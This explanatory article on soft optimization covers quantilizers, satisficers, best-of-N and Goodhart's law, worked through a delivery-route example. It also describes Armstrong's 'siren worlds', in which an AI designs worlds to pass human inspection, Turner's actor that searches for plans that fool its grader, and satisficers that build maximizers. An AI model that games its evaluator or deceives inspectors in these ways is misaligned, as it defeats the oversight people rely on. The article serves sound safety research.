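# Does softening a planner's final choice reduce extreme optimization pressure?

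## What a planner does and what it means to soften its choice

A planner is a system that generates candidate plans, scores each one and picks one to carry out. Delivery routing software, factory schedulers and chess programs all work this way. Most planners pick the plan with the highest score, which is sensible if the score accurately reflects what people want. If it doesn't, a plan may rank highest because of a scoring error, and the planner will carry it out anyway.

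One family of proposals from AI safety research keeps the planner's scoring unchanged but softens its final choice, using a rule that does not always pick the top-scoring plan. This approach is also called "soft" or "mild" optimization. *Soft optimizer*, a reference article on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a request for one pink car. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer may carry on, because a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car outranks one with a probability of 0.999, and more effort can always raise the probability slightly. Whether softening the final choice removes the danger is disputed, partly because a planner may have done much of its selecting before then.

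### Search, score and final choice

A delivery planner might have to route a van that makes 120 stops in one day. The number of possible orders for those stops has 199 digits, so no software can check them all. The planner instead works in three steps. First, the search generates a manageable set of routes, say 1,024, called the candidate pool. Next, the planner gives each route a score, a single number that could be based on the predicted finishing time, with earlier finishes scoring higher. The final choice then picks one route from the pool.

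The usual final choice is argmax, the rule that picks the plan with the highest score. If $C$ is the candidate pool and $s(x)$ is the score of plan $x$, the planner carries out

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in C} s(x).$$

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. It describes argmax as the simplest model of optimization for an agent that stands outside its environment, and most other optimization as a variant of argmax.

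True value is how good a plan is as judged by the people the planner serves. For the van, that means parcels at the right doors, a lunch break for the driver and nobody hurt in the street. A predicted finishing time captures only a little of this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes this gap in its formal model. The designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent does not know it and optimizes an approximation.

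Suppose the map wrongly lists a pedestrian market street as an empty road. One of the 1,024 routes cuts through the market eight times. It has the earliest predicted finish, but it is a terrible route. A plan like this, which has low true value but scores very high because of an error in the score, is called an exploit plan. Exploit plans can arise without anyone planting the error or the planner searching for it.

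The options a planner ranks highest tend to be overestimated, even when its estimates are unbiased on average. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example with ten possible actions and unbiased estimates of their value. Five actions are worth \$10 each, and the planner's estimates of them are typically off by about \$2. The other five lose \$20 each, and those estimates are typically off by about \$100. The highest estimate belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five noisier estimates will probably land well above \$10. According to the article, the problem gets worse with more options, since a larger set gives more chances for a large upward error.

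The last ingredient is the base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan without this selection and serves as the reference for measuring it. For the van, a natural choice is the spread of routes that experienced drivers would take. Companies hold records of such routes. For example, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes a public data set of 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five US metropolitan areas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested the same kind of reference for AI systems in *New paper* (2015), with each action weighted by how likely a human is to perform it.

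But human habits are not always better than software. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers who departed from the recommended route tended to favour the nearest next stop. Their routes and travel times were longer than the predicted optimum, especially among inexperienced drivers. A base distribution therefore reflects ordinary plans, which can be mediocre. It can also differ from the candidate pool, since a search may find routes that no driver would think of.

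### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four kinds.

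In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. The route with the earliest predicted finish will probably finish later than predicted, because its traffic estimates are more likely than most to be too optimistic. In the extremal kind, plans with extreme scores lie outside the range in which score and true value were correlated. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

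The causal kind arises when acting on a correlation breaks it. If a dispatcher sends forty vans down a quiet street because quiet streets are fast, the street is no longer quiet. In the adversarial kind, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

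Softening mainly targets the extremal kind. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends picking an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that it leads into a domain very different from the one in which people learned the proxy. In the post's example, a score and a true value are positively correlated and follow a bell curve, but only combinations inside a large circle around the average are possible. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest score, more draws at first improve both the winner's score and its true value. With enough draws, though, the winner lies at the edge of the circle, near the point of highest possible score, where the true value is only average, because the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation.

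Without that boundary the reversal disappears, which is why softening is the wrong tool for purely regressional error. In that case, Garrabrant advises taking the top scorer anyway, because its expected true value is still higher than that of the alternatives even though its score is an overestimate. This advice depends on a higher score implying a higher expected true value, which is not true in the ten-action example because the errors differ so much in size. Demski and Garrabrant describe the standard remedy, a Bayesian estimate that pulls noisy scores back toward typical values, but add that it is often too hard to compute and only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

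The frequency of very large errors also affects how badly the extremes mislead. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) compared light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. When both the true value and the error had light tails, dependence between them did not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. They also constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimization occurs.

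Softening is less closely connected to the other two kinds, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that in causal cases an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one. Restraint may therefore help, but the real fix is to understand what causes what. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that adversaries can rig a few extreme options more easily than all of them, which is some reason to avoid the extremes. An adversary can also arise inside the planner's own search. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of plans is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, and they expect this kind of failure only at the highest levels of optimization.

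### Measuring optimization pressure

Phrases like "optimizing too hard" need a unit. Optimization pressure is how far the plans that a planner carries out are concentrated relative to the base distribution. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simple measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the optimizer achieved, and find the probability $p$ that the base distribution would have produced one at least as good. The optimization power in bits is

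$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

Each bit halves the possibilities. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. If the van's 1,024 routes are equally likely under the base distribution, picking the single top-scoring route counts as 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

The measure uses only the ranking, so second place out of three gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as first or barely better than third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such proposals, raises this objection but finds no fully satisfactory replacement that takes the size of the differences into account.

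A planner that chooses at random does not produce one outcome, so its pressure calls for a comparison between two whole distributions. The usual tool is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the planner carries out plan $x$, and $Q(x)$ for the probability of that plan under the base distribution. Then

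$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The fraction is how many times more likely a plan has become. The formula takes the logarithm of that number and averages it over the plans the planner carries out. If the planner follows the base distribution, the divergence is zero. If it always picks one particular route out of 1,024 equally likely ones, the divergence is 10 bits, as before. If it picks evenly among the 64 best, each of those has become 16 times more likely, which gives 4 bits.

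OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence in this way, to measure how much a proxy has been optimized. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Nats are like bits but use natural logarithms, so 10 nats is about 14 bits, roughly as selective as picking one option in 22,000.

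KL divergence is an average, so it can hide a concentrated risk. Suppose a planner tosses a coin each morning, following the base distribution on heads and taking the top-scoring route on tails. Its divergence is also almost exactly 4 bits. Yet it takes the top-scoring route about half the time, while the planner that draws evenly from the best 64 takes it once in 64. If that route is the one through the market, the coin-tossing planner is much less safe.

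### The case for softening

Three softened rules recur in the literature. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold, such as any route with a predicted finish before five o'clock. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by score. Temperature sampling draws each plan with probability proportional to $Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$, so a low temperature $T$ strongly favours high scores and a high $T$ leaves the base distribution almost unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this exponential weighting both to a whole distribution and to a batch of samples.

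The reasoning behind all three can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Exploit plans sit at the very top of the scores, and many acceptable plans score nearly as well.
2. Exploit plans are rare in the pool from which the planner makes its choice.
3. The rule does not give rare plans much more weight than their share of that pool.
4. There is one choice, and the chosen plan contains no harder optimizer.

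Therefore, a softened choice seldom carries out an exploit plan.

In the van example, suppose the market route is the only exploit plan among the 1,024, and the next 63 routes are all decent, with predicted finishes at most twenty minutes later. Argmax always picks the market route. An even draw from the top 64 picks it with probability 1/64, about 1.6 percent, and delays the predicted finish by at most twenty minutes. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that if only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe.

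The first premise provides the 63 substitutes and keeps the loss from softening small. The second concerns where the errors lie. If 40 of the top 64 routes used the market street, the same even draw would pick one of them more often than not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares similar cases using five possible outputs, whose average true value under the base distribution is 0.3085. When the faulty score favours outputs that are rare and bad, stronger selection first raises the average true value to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. When the largest error falls on an output that is already common, stronger selection lowers the average from the start.

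The third premise restricts the rule itself. The even draw from the top 64 multiplies the market route's share by 16, from about 0.1 percent to 1.6 percent. The coin-tossing planner multiplies it by more than 500, which violates the premise even though both have the same KL divergence.

The fourth premise is needed because a plan can include further choices. For example, one candidate plan for the van might be to give the day's parcels to a subcontractor whose software always takes the fastest predicted route. If the planner mildly selects this plan, argmax still chooses the route. MIRI calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since building a maximizer can be a very effective way to meet a threshold. *Soft optimizer* therefore holds that a plan to build a second AI that optimizes harder should not count as mild, however little effort the first system spends on it.

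## Where the selection happens: the search or the final choice

The case for softening depends on exploit plans being rare in the pool the planner chooses from. How rare they are depends on how the search filled the pool. If the search proposes plans without using their scores, exploit plans will be about as rare in the pool as they are in the base distribution. If it keeps only the highest-scoring plans, exploit plans may be common in the pool. If they are, softening the final choice comes too late to help much.

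### One million routes

Suppose the delivery van has 1,000,000 possible routes, all equally likely under the base distribution. Ten of them are exploit plans that cut through the pedestrian market, and the error in the map gives these ten the highest scores. The scores of the other 999,990 routes are accurate.

A planner that scores every route and then uses argmax always carries out a market route. Selecting one route in a million takes 19.9 bits of optimization pressure.

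Suppose the planner instead draws evenly from the top 1 percent. That group contains 10,000 routes, ten of which use the market, so the chance of carrying out an exploit plan is 0.1 percent. Each route in the group has become 100 times more likely, so the pressure is 6.6 bits.

A planner can be just as safe with argmax if it searches less. Let it draw 100 routes at random, score only those and carry out the best one. It will take a market route only if one turns up among the 100 draws, and the chance of that is

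$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.1\%.$$

Finally, suppose the planner scores all million routes, keeps the best 20 and picks one of those at random. Ten of the 20 go through the market, so the planner carries out an exploit plan half the time, even though the top-scoring route has only a 1-in-20 chance of being picked.

| How the planner picks a route | Chance of an exploit plan | Optimization pressure |
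|---|---|---|
| Argmax over all 1,000,000 | 100% | 19.9 bits |
| Even draw from the best 20 | 50% | 15.6 bits |
| Even draw from the top 1% | 0.1% | 6.6 bits |
| Argmax over 100 random routes | about 0.1% | 5.2 bits |

Choosing uniformly at random from the best 20 routes removed only 4.3 of the 19.9 bits. With $K$ plans in the pool, the final choice controls at most $\log_2 K$ bits, and $\log_2 20$ is 4.3, so no other rule for choosing from the pool could have removed more. The other 15.6 bits came from the search, which had already discarded 999,980 routes.

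Enlarging the pool reduces optimization pressure slowly, by one bit per doubling. Drawing evenly from the best 100 routes carries a 10 percent risk, from the best 1,000 a 1 percent risk, and from the best 10,000 a 0.1 percent risk. With a pool of ten or fewer, softening the choice does not reduce the risk.

The same final rule works much better after a less selective search. If the planner draws 100 routes at random and picks evenly from the best 20, the chance of a market route is 0.005 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if it takes the best one. The even draw divides the risk by 20 here, but only by two after the full search, because a random batch of 100 almost never contains more than one market route. The van is slower, however, because the average pick beats about 90 percent of all routes, whereas the best of 100 beats about 99 percent.

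### Why best-of-N is mild

Drawing $N$ samples at random and keeping the one with the highest score is known as best-of-N. Its last step is plain argmax, yet it cannot favour any plan very strongly, because a plan has to be in the batch to win. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of plan $x$ under the base distribution, the probability that $x$ appears anywhere in $N$ draws is at most $N\,Q(x)$. The probability $P(x)$ that the planner carries it out therefore satisfies

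$$P(x) \le N\,Q(x).$$

This cap holds for every plan and every group of plans, however wrong their scores. Market routes make up 1 in 100,000 of the base distribution, so best-of-100 selects one at most 1 time in 1,000. A larger error on the map would not raise that limit, because the score does not affect which routes enter the batch.

The KL divergence takes a few more steps. Give each plan a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so the base density is 1. The best of $N$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $N$ of them do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the winner's density, $N u^{N-1}$. In nats, the divergence is then

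$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ under the winner's density. The formula assumes that plans do not tie and that no single plan takes up much of the base distribution. Otherwise the divergence is smaller.

An even draw from the top $1/N$ makes every plan in that group $N$ times more likely, so its divergence is exactly $\ln N$. At $N = 100$, the divergence is 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) for best-of-N and 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) for the even draw. The gap stays below 1 nat for any $N$.

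Best-of-N diverges less because its winner sometimes falls outside the top 1 percent, which happens 37 percent of the time with 100 draws. On average the winner ranks about 9,900th out of the million routes, compared with about 5,000th for an even draw from the top 1 percent. Yet both rules make the very highest scorers about 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. The even draw therefore gets better routes on average for the same exposure to exploit plans, which is part of the formal case for quantilizers.

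A random search becomes less mild as $N$ grows, and with enough draws it can be as unsafe as ranking every route. In the van example, the chance of a market route rises to 9.5 percent with 10,000 draws, 63 percent with 100,000 and 99.995 percent with a million. At 100,000 draws the pressure is 15.2 bits, close to the 15.6 bits from drawing evenly among the best 20 routes, and the risks are similar.

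The cap is also only as good as the source of the samples. If engineers have trained the generator to produce high-scoring routes, best-of-N still multiplies no route's probability by more than $N$. But a market route may now start from a probability far above 1 in 100,000. (Best-of-N is a common way to pick among a language model's answers, and researchers have measured how the quality of those answers changes with $N$.)

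### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The idea that the amount of searching is itself dangerous is older than these methods. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagined an evil AI that people keep confined and use only to design future worlds. A world comes about only if people inspect its design and approve it. The AI must otherwise behave honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of designs. It would look for the most miserable world that would pass inspection, which Armstrong named a siren world. He expected a superintelligent AI to find one, because a world is far more complicated than any set of checks and has plenty of room for things the checks miss.

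The evil AI is only there to show that siren worlds can exist. If they can, a search through every possible world will find them, whoever runs it. Armstrong granted that good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to conceal it. He still thought that a search for the best inspection result would go wrong, because the winner would probably be a "marketing world", where everything serves to impress the inspector. Nobody intends such a world to be bad, but puppets that display happiness constantly could impress an inspector more than truly happy people, who don't spend all day displaying it.

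Here the inspection result is the score, and both kinds of world are exploit plans. In Armstrong's view, adding more checks would not help. If a summary figure is followed by an automated check and then a brief human inspection, the search will favour worlds that get past all three.

He proposed that instead of searching for the best world, people could set a threshold at worlds they would call really great and pick at random among those that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds would meet it too, but the merely acceptable worlds would greatly outnumber them. This is the even draw from the top 1 percent on a larger scale, and it also relies on bad options being outnumbered.

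Armstrong also considered picking the highest-scoring world from a limited random sample. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly include no siren or marketing worlds, but it would probably include no good worlds either. He guessed that finding good ones would take a sample of at least a trillion. Enlarging the sample improves the best world available but also raises the odds of including a siren or marketing world.

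In the comments, Armstrong illustrated the tension with numbers. Suppose 1 world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and 1 in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. A search through $10^{102}$ random worlds should then find about 100 acceptable ones, with only about a $10^{-18}$ chance of finding a siren or marketing world. The range of safe search sizes is wide because he assumed that acceptable worlds are $10^{20}$ times more common than bad ones that look better. He offered the figures as an example and had no way to estimate the real ratio.

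One commenter proposed taking the first acceptable world that a random search finds, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With his numbers, the risk drops to about $10^{-20}$. It also no longer grows with the length of the search, because a later world with a higher score cannot displace an acceptable one.

Armstrong also suggested building the pool from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices that matter for humanity's future give about 33 million possible worlds. With so few worlds, a marketing world is unlikely to appear by accident, and because the choices are important, at least one world is likely to be acceptable. He required that none of the choices create an AI that itself optimizes for passing the inspection. A commenter doubted that anyone could guarantee this. Even a decision as small as buying shares in an AI start-up might lead, years later, to a system with a reason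 to influence the inspection that helped to create it.

Other commenters questioned whether exploit worlds are rare among the acceptable ones. AIs with slightly wrong values are probably more common than AIs with exactly the right values, and the worlds they run might look excellent. In that case, a random pick among good-looking worlds would not be safe. Armstrong called this interesting and did not rebut it.

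When someone asked why the evil AI could not present only bad worlds, Armstrong conceded more directly that random choice would give no protection in that case and would probably be more trouble than taking the top scorer. He did not explain why, but a lower bar plausibly leaves the AI more room to include misery. He added that a neutral AI would also present a marketing world if it maximized the inspection result. His remedy therefore requires people to sample directly from the possible worlds. If they sample from an optimizer's shortlist instead, the remedy resembles the even draw from the best 20 routes.

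### Whether a lower bar improves what the score leaves out

Some commenters rejected the more basic claim that the top-scoring world is likely to be worse than a random acceptable one. The top-scoring world probably doesn't have the highest true value, but its true value need not be low. If score and true value are unrelated among the worlds above the bar, the top scorer is on average as good as a random pick. And because people chose the score to track true value, the top scorer might even be the better choice. Lowering the bar lets in worlds that are better in ways the score ignores, but also worlds that are worse.

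Armstrong answered that resources are finite. Suppose people want both apples and bananas, but the score counts only bananas. The top-scoring world would probably devote all its resources to bananas and have no apples. A commenter replied that good things often occur together. An engineer who optimizes a car for speed and efficiency will get an aerodynamic shape without asking for one, and a society with excellent education and a fair distribution of wealth will probably have little crime. Armstrong took this to show only that some worlds do well on both counts, and that the world that does best on one need not be among them.

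The driver's lunch break shows why a trade-off of this kind does not by itself justify a lower bar. An hour's lunch delays the finish by an hour, so the fastest routes leave it out. Suppose the planner accepts any route that finishes within an hour of the fastest and picks one at random. In some of the newly acceptable routes the extra time goes to lunch, but in others it goes to detours and traffic jams. If one acceptable route in ten includes lunch, the driver misses lunch nine days out of ten, on average.

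A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that the random pick would work better if it favoured plausible worlds, because people would actually bring those about, and they already reflect much of what people want. Nearly all experienced drivers' routes include lunch, so a random pick among the faster ones would usually include it too. The improvement comes from the base distribution, and lowering the threshold only preserves it. Softening's direct effect is to make a rare disaster less likely, which matters even if the typical plan gets no better.

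A reader later asked Armstrong whether he still saw the post as a case against optimizing or now preferred to model uncertainty and human preferences more carefully. He largely agreed with the second view but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

### Searching for plans that fool the grader

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a related argument about planners in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose people want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will yield. Turner argued that if the designers succeed in making the actor seek the highest possible grades, it will seek only those. It would then favor a plan that tricks the grader into predicting a vast number of diamonds, whether or not the plan produces any. The actor is thus searching for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that cause a system to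 make a serious mistake. It can do this without tampering with any equipment. For example, if the grade were how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after some thought, the actor would look for plans that exploit flaws in Einstein's judgment.

Turner illustrated the point with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, which gives him a reason to fool her by exploiting any weakness in her judgement. In the other, she makes him care about working hard, so he has no such reason.

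Turner did not think a better grader was a realistic solution. He was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. One large overestimate, on any plan the actor can devise, is enough for the grader to fail. He expected the difficulty to be manageable if the actor had only a few possible actions, but he thought a smart actor would find seriously misleading ones once an action could be three paragraphs of English.

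Turner did not object to comparing plans as such. Someone who thinks of a few ways to spend a free day and picks the one that sounds best is using a grader, but is trying to have fun. Someone who wants the most fun-seeming plan possible would happily accept one that only seems fun. Turner's test was whether the person would want to be given the plan they would rate highest of all, to carry out. The first person would be wary, because a plan rated that highly may well contain a trick.

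Several researchers replied that strong selection among plans is unavoidable. A useful AI has to prefer some plans to others by some internal standard, and if the standard is slightly wrong, the plans it prefers can be bad. In one critic's version of the school example, the mother slightly misses her target and her son comes to value challenging work for its own sake. He might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades, without ever trying to fool anyone. The same critic doubted that considering only two or three plans is safe in itself, because those plans are not random and it matters what process produced them.

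Others argued that removing the grader only moves the conflict elsewhere, because an AI that directly values diamonds may understand "diamond" differently from its designers. Suppose it finds a cheaper manufacturing process that introduces impurities. The AI could consider this an excellent idea, while the designers might see it as an exploit. The AI has no internal conflict between actor and grader, but it still seeks plans that score well by its own values, including some that score badly by the designers'.

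Turner accepted that an agent with imperfect values can make terrible mistakes. He agreed, for example, that the hard-working boy might read about the brain and ask a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration. But the boy would want to avoid that error if he noticed it, whereas the grade-seeking actor deliberately looks for errors in the grader. Turner's main critic was not convinced that instilling good values is easier than building a good grader. A grader that examined both the finished plan and the reasoning behind it would be much harder to fool. The dispute came down to which of these two difficult engineering problems is harder, and neither side had a measurement to settle it.

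### How far sampling answers Turner's argument

Random sampling removes the actor that Turner worried about. Nobody selected the 100 random routes for their ability to fool the grader, so market routes appear only as often as chance produces them. The cap of $N$ then limits the damage, however easy the grader is to fool. The grader only has to rank a batch of mostly ordinary plans reasonably well, rather than withstand every possible plan.

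A planner can still fool the grader without aiming to while it searches, though. One that draws a million routes at random and keeps the highest-graded ends up in the market almost every time. An actor that seeks high grades is more dangerous because it can get there in far fewer attempts, for instance by using the scores of earlier plans to decide what to try next.

Sampling offers little protection if the actor still generates the proposals and the planner only softens its choice among them. In the van example, the full search returned ten good routes along with the ten exploits because only ten exploits existed. In a richer space of plans, an actor might return 20 proposals that all rely on small variations of one trick, and sampling evenly among them would always select an exploit.

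Turner and a colleague also asked what base distribution a planner should sample from, and whether any threshold exists above which most plans yield real diamonds. With a uniform distribution over plans, there can easily be no such threshold. Suppose that only ten of the million routes are any good, that they rank just below the ten market routes, and that all the rest are useless. An even draw from the best 20 gives a 50 percent chance of a good route. No other cutoff does better, because a narrower group has a higher proportion of exploits and a wider one adds useless routes. With best-of-N, the chance of a good route peaks at only 25 percent, at about 69,000 draws, where the chance of a market route is 50 percent.

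Another researcher answered that the base distribution should imitate people, and that the strength of selection should depend on how reliable the score is for ordinary plans. He agreed that a uniform distribution would require so much selection that the score would have to be extremely accurate. Imitating experienced drivers makes the problem far easier. Suppose one in ten of their routes is good and only one in a million goes through the market, because they know the street is closed to traffic. Thirty draws then include at least one good route about 96 percent of the time, and the chance of carrying out a market route is at most 3 in 100,000.

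## Satisficing: accepting any plan that is good enough

The oldest softened rule comes from economics. In the early 1950s, economists usually assumed that people know all their options, can work out what each would lead to, and choose the best. The social scientist Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could do these calculations for even a moderately complex decision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that people often examine options one at a time and take the first that meets some standard, which he called the aspiration level. In a paper the following year, he used the word "satisfice" for this way of choosing.

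In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as acceptable. Simon argued that treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike can be rational, even though $25,000 is clearly better, because offers often arrive one after another and the owner must accept or reject each before seeing the next. In that case the owner never has both offers to compare.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of choosing a chess move. Simon estimated that from a middle-game position, there are about $10^{24}$ legal sequences of eight moves by each side. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

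Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described satisficing as a rule for ending a search. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, also defines it as a search for an option that meets an aspiration level. In AI safety, the word covers any agent that accepts plans above a threshold, including one that scores every possible plan before it accepts any.

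### Stopping early and choosing late

The difference matters for the van with a million possible routes, ten of which go through the pedestrian market and wrongly have the highest scores. Suppose any route in the top 1 percent is good enough. A planner that examines routes in random order and takes the first good one will stop after 100 routes on average, with a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a market route. A planner that scores all million routes and then picks one of the good ones at random, each equally likely, has the same chance of choosing a market route but scores 10,000 times as many routes.

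The planner that scored every route now has the ten market routes at the top of its list, and only the even draw keeps it from using one. If an engineer later replaces the draw with "take the best", the van will go through the market every day. The planner that stops early has no comparable risk at the last step, because 999 times in 1,000 it never scored a market route.

Stopping early also comes with a simple guarantee, as long as the search draws plans independently from the base distribution. Let $a$ be the share of that distribution that is good enough, and let $x$ be a good-enough plan with probability $Q(x)$. The planner carries out $x$ if it rejects some number of plans and then draws $x$. Adding up the possibilities gives

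$$P(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-a)^{k-1}Q(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{a}.$$

No plan becomes more than $1/a$ times as likely as it was. If 1 percent of routes are acceptable, that limit is 100. But the limit depends on the threshold. If a customer demands a finish so early that only the market routes appear to meet it, $a$ is 1 in 100,000, and the planner will keep drawing until it finds one.

Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce. He noted that this tends to leave only about one satisfactory option, which would be dangerous for a planner with a faulty score. Suppose the van's planner halves its acceptable share each week because good routes keep turning up. The risk of choosing a market route doubles each week, from 0.1 percent to 12.8 percent after seven weeks, and after ten weeks only market routes qualify. By then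 an average search examines 100,000 routes. A person would have lowered their standards long before, but a fast computer might still search that many routes easily.

### Three ways to paint one car pink

A programmer can define a satisficing AI precisely in at least three ways, and the resulting AIs behave very differently when asked for one pink car. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a website about AI alignment, uses this example to distinguish satisficing from mildness.

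One way is to cap the utility, the number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Let it be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car is then worth nothing in itself. The agent still maximizes expected utility, however, which here equals the probability that at least one car is pink, and a second car is good insurance. Suppose each paint job independently fails one time in 1,000, perhaps because the paint peels. After painting $k$ cars, the agent's expected utility is

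$$1-0.001^{k}.$$

This is 0.999 for one car and 0.999999 for two, and it never reaches 1, so another car always adds something. The utility ignores the paint, the money and the owners' objections, so even the smallest gain is worth pursuing. More generally, according to Arbital, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe if one more erg (a tiny unit of energy) can always slightly improve the expected outcome.

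A penalty for using resources would stop it. If each car painted carried a penalty of 0.01 units of utility, the agent would paint only one, because a second adds less than 0.001 before the penalty. The designers would then have to penalize the use of everything they care about, and an agent that maximizes the total would favour using whatever they left out. Arbital raises a similar worry about penalties for side effects. An agent that tries as hard as possible to keep its impact low may choose a plan far from any sensible one to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score on a slightly flawed impact measure.

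A second approach lets the agent carry out any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. Painting one car pink easily meets the threshold, and so does covering the galaxy with pink cars, at perhaps 0.99999999. The agent is therefore allowed to choose the extreme plan but not required to, which is an improvement on the capped utility. The agent is also allowed to build a maximizer and give it the job, a problem that a later section covers.

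The remaining option, which Simon proposed, is to take the first acceptable plan found. The result then depends on the order of the search. If the search starts with what people usually do, it will soon reach "buy a tin of pink paint and paint the car" and stop there. If it starts with the most powerful tools available, it may stop at a plan to seize a car factory. Simon recognized that his theory didn't explain this order. When a chess player has several ways to force checkmate, he wrote, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine them. This problem doesn't arise for the house seller, because the buyers determine the order in which offers arrive.

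### What the threshold leaves undecided

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong's main objection to satisficers in AI was that nobody had defined their behaviour. He had already argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, but he now thought this gap was the deeper problem. The threshold does not require the agent to minimize anything, although people imagine it doing only the minimum required.

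His example is an agent whose utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it builds, plus some strange bonuses at enormous numbers. It needs an expected utility of only 0.5, and within the next minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough. The agent might press the button and do nothing else, but other plans meet the goal equally well. It might send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or it might write an enormous Harry Potter story, force people on the internet to invent creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best of them.

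The agent could even adopt an unrelated goal. If pressing the button would raise some other quantity, an agent that maximizes that quantity will press it, and if pressing would lower the quantity, an agent that minimizes it will press. So Armstrong argued that, for almost any quantity, the satisficer can become an agent that pushes it to one extreme or the other and still get its paperclip.

A commenter argued that maximizers are easier to analyse because an observer can often work out from the problem alone what the best solution must look like, while a satisficer's choice among good-enough solutions depends on the details of its algorithm. Simon had found the same thing with his chess players, but there it was a gap in a theory of human behaviour, and people mostly choose from familiar options. An AI's options may include some that no person would consider.

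Other commenters thought a threshold on utility made no sense. Utility is supposed to include everything an agent wants, so an agent that stops at "enough" must want something else, such as rest. On this view, a satisficer is a maximizer that prefers to use less effort. Economists had made the same argument against Simon. In his Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that George Stigler had treated search as utility maximization: a buyer keeps looking for a used car until the cost of looking further exceeds the benefit. Simon objected that the buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex to optimize.

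The commenters' point is weaker when the threshold applies to a score, which leaves out much of what people want. Passing up a route that is predicted to finish a few minutes earlier is coherent if the designers distrust the prediction. They still have to specify what the planner should do instead, and the planner's safety depends on that choice. Suppose the planner has scored all one million routes, 10,000 of them are acceptable, and the route through the market is also the shortest way across town.

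| Rule for choosing among the 10,000 acceptable routes | Chance of a market route |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% |
| Fewest kilometres | 100% |
| Even draw | 0.1% |
| Lowest acceptable score | 0% |

The threshold is the same in every row. Breaking ties by "fewest kilometres" is argmax on a second score, even though it seems modest, and that score can also contain an error that favours the market. For the pink car, a rule that picks the cheapest acceptable plan might lead the agent to steal the paint.

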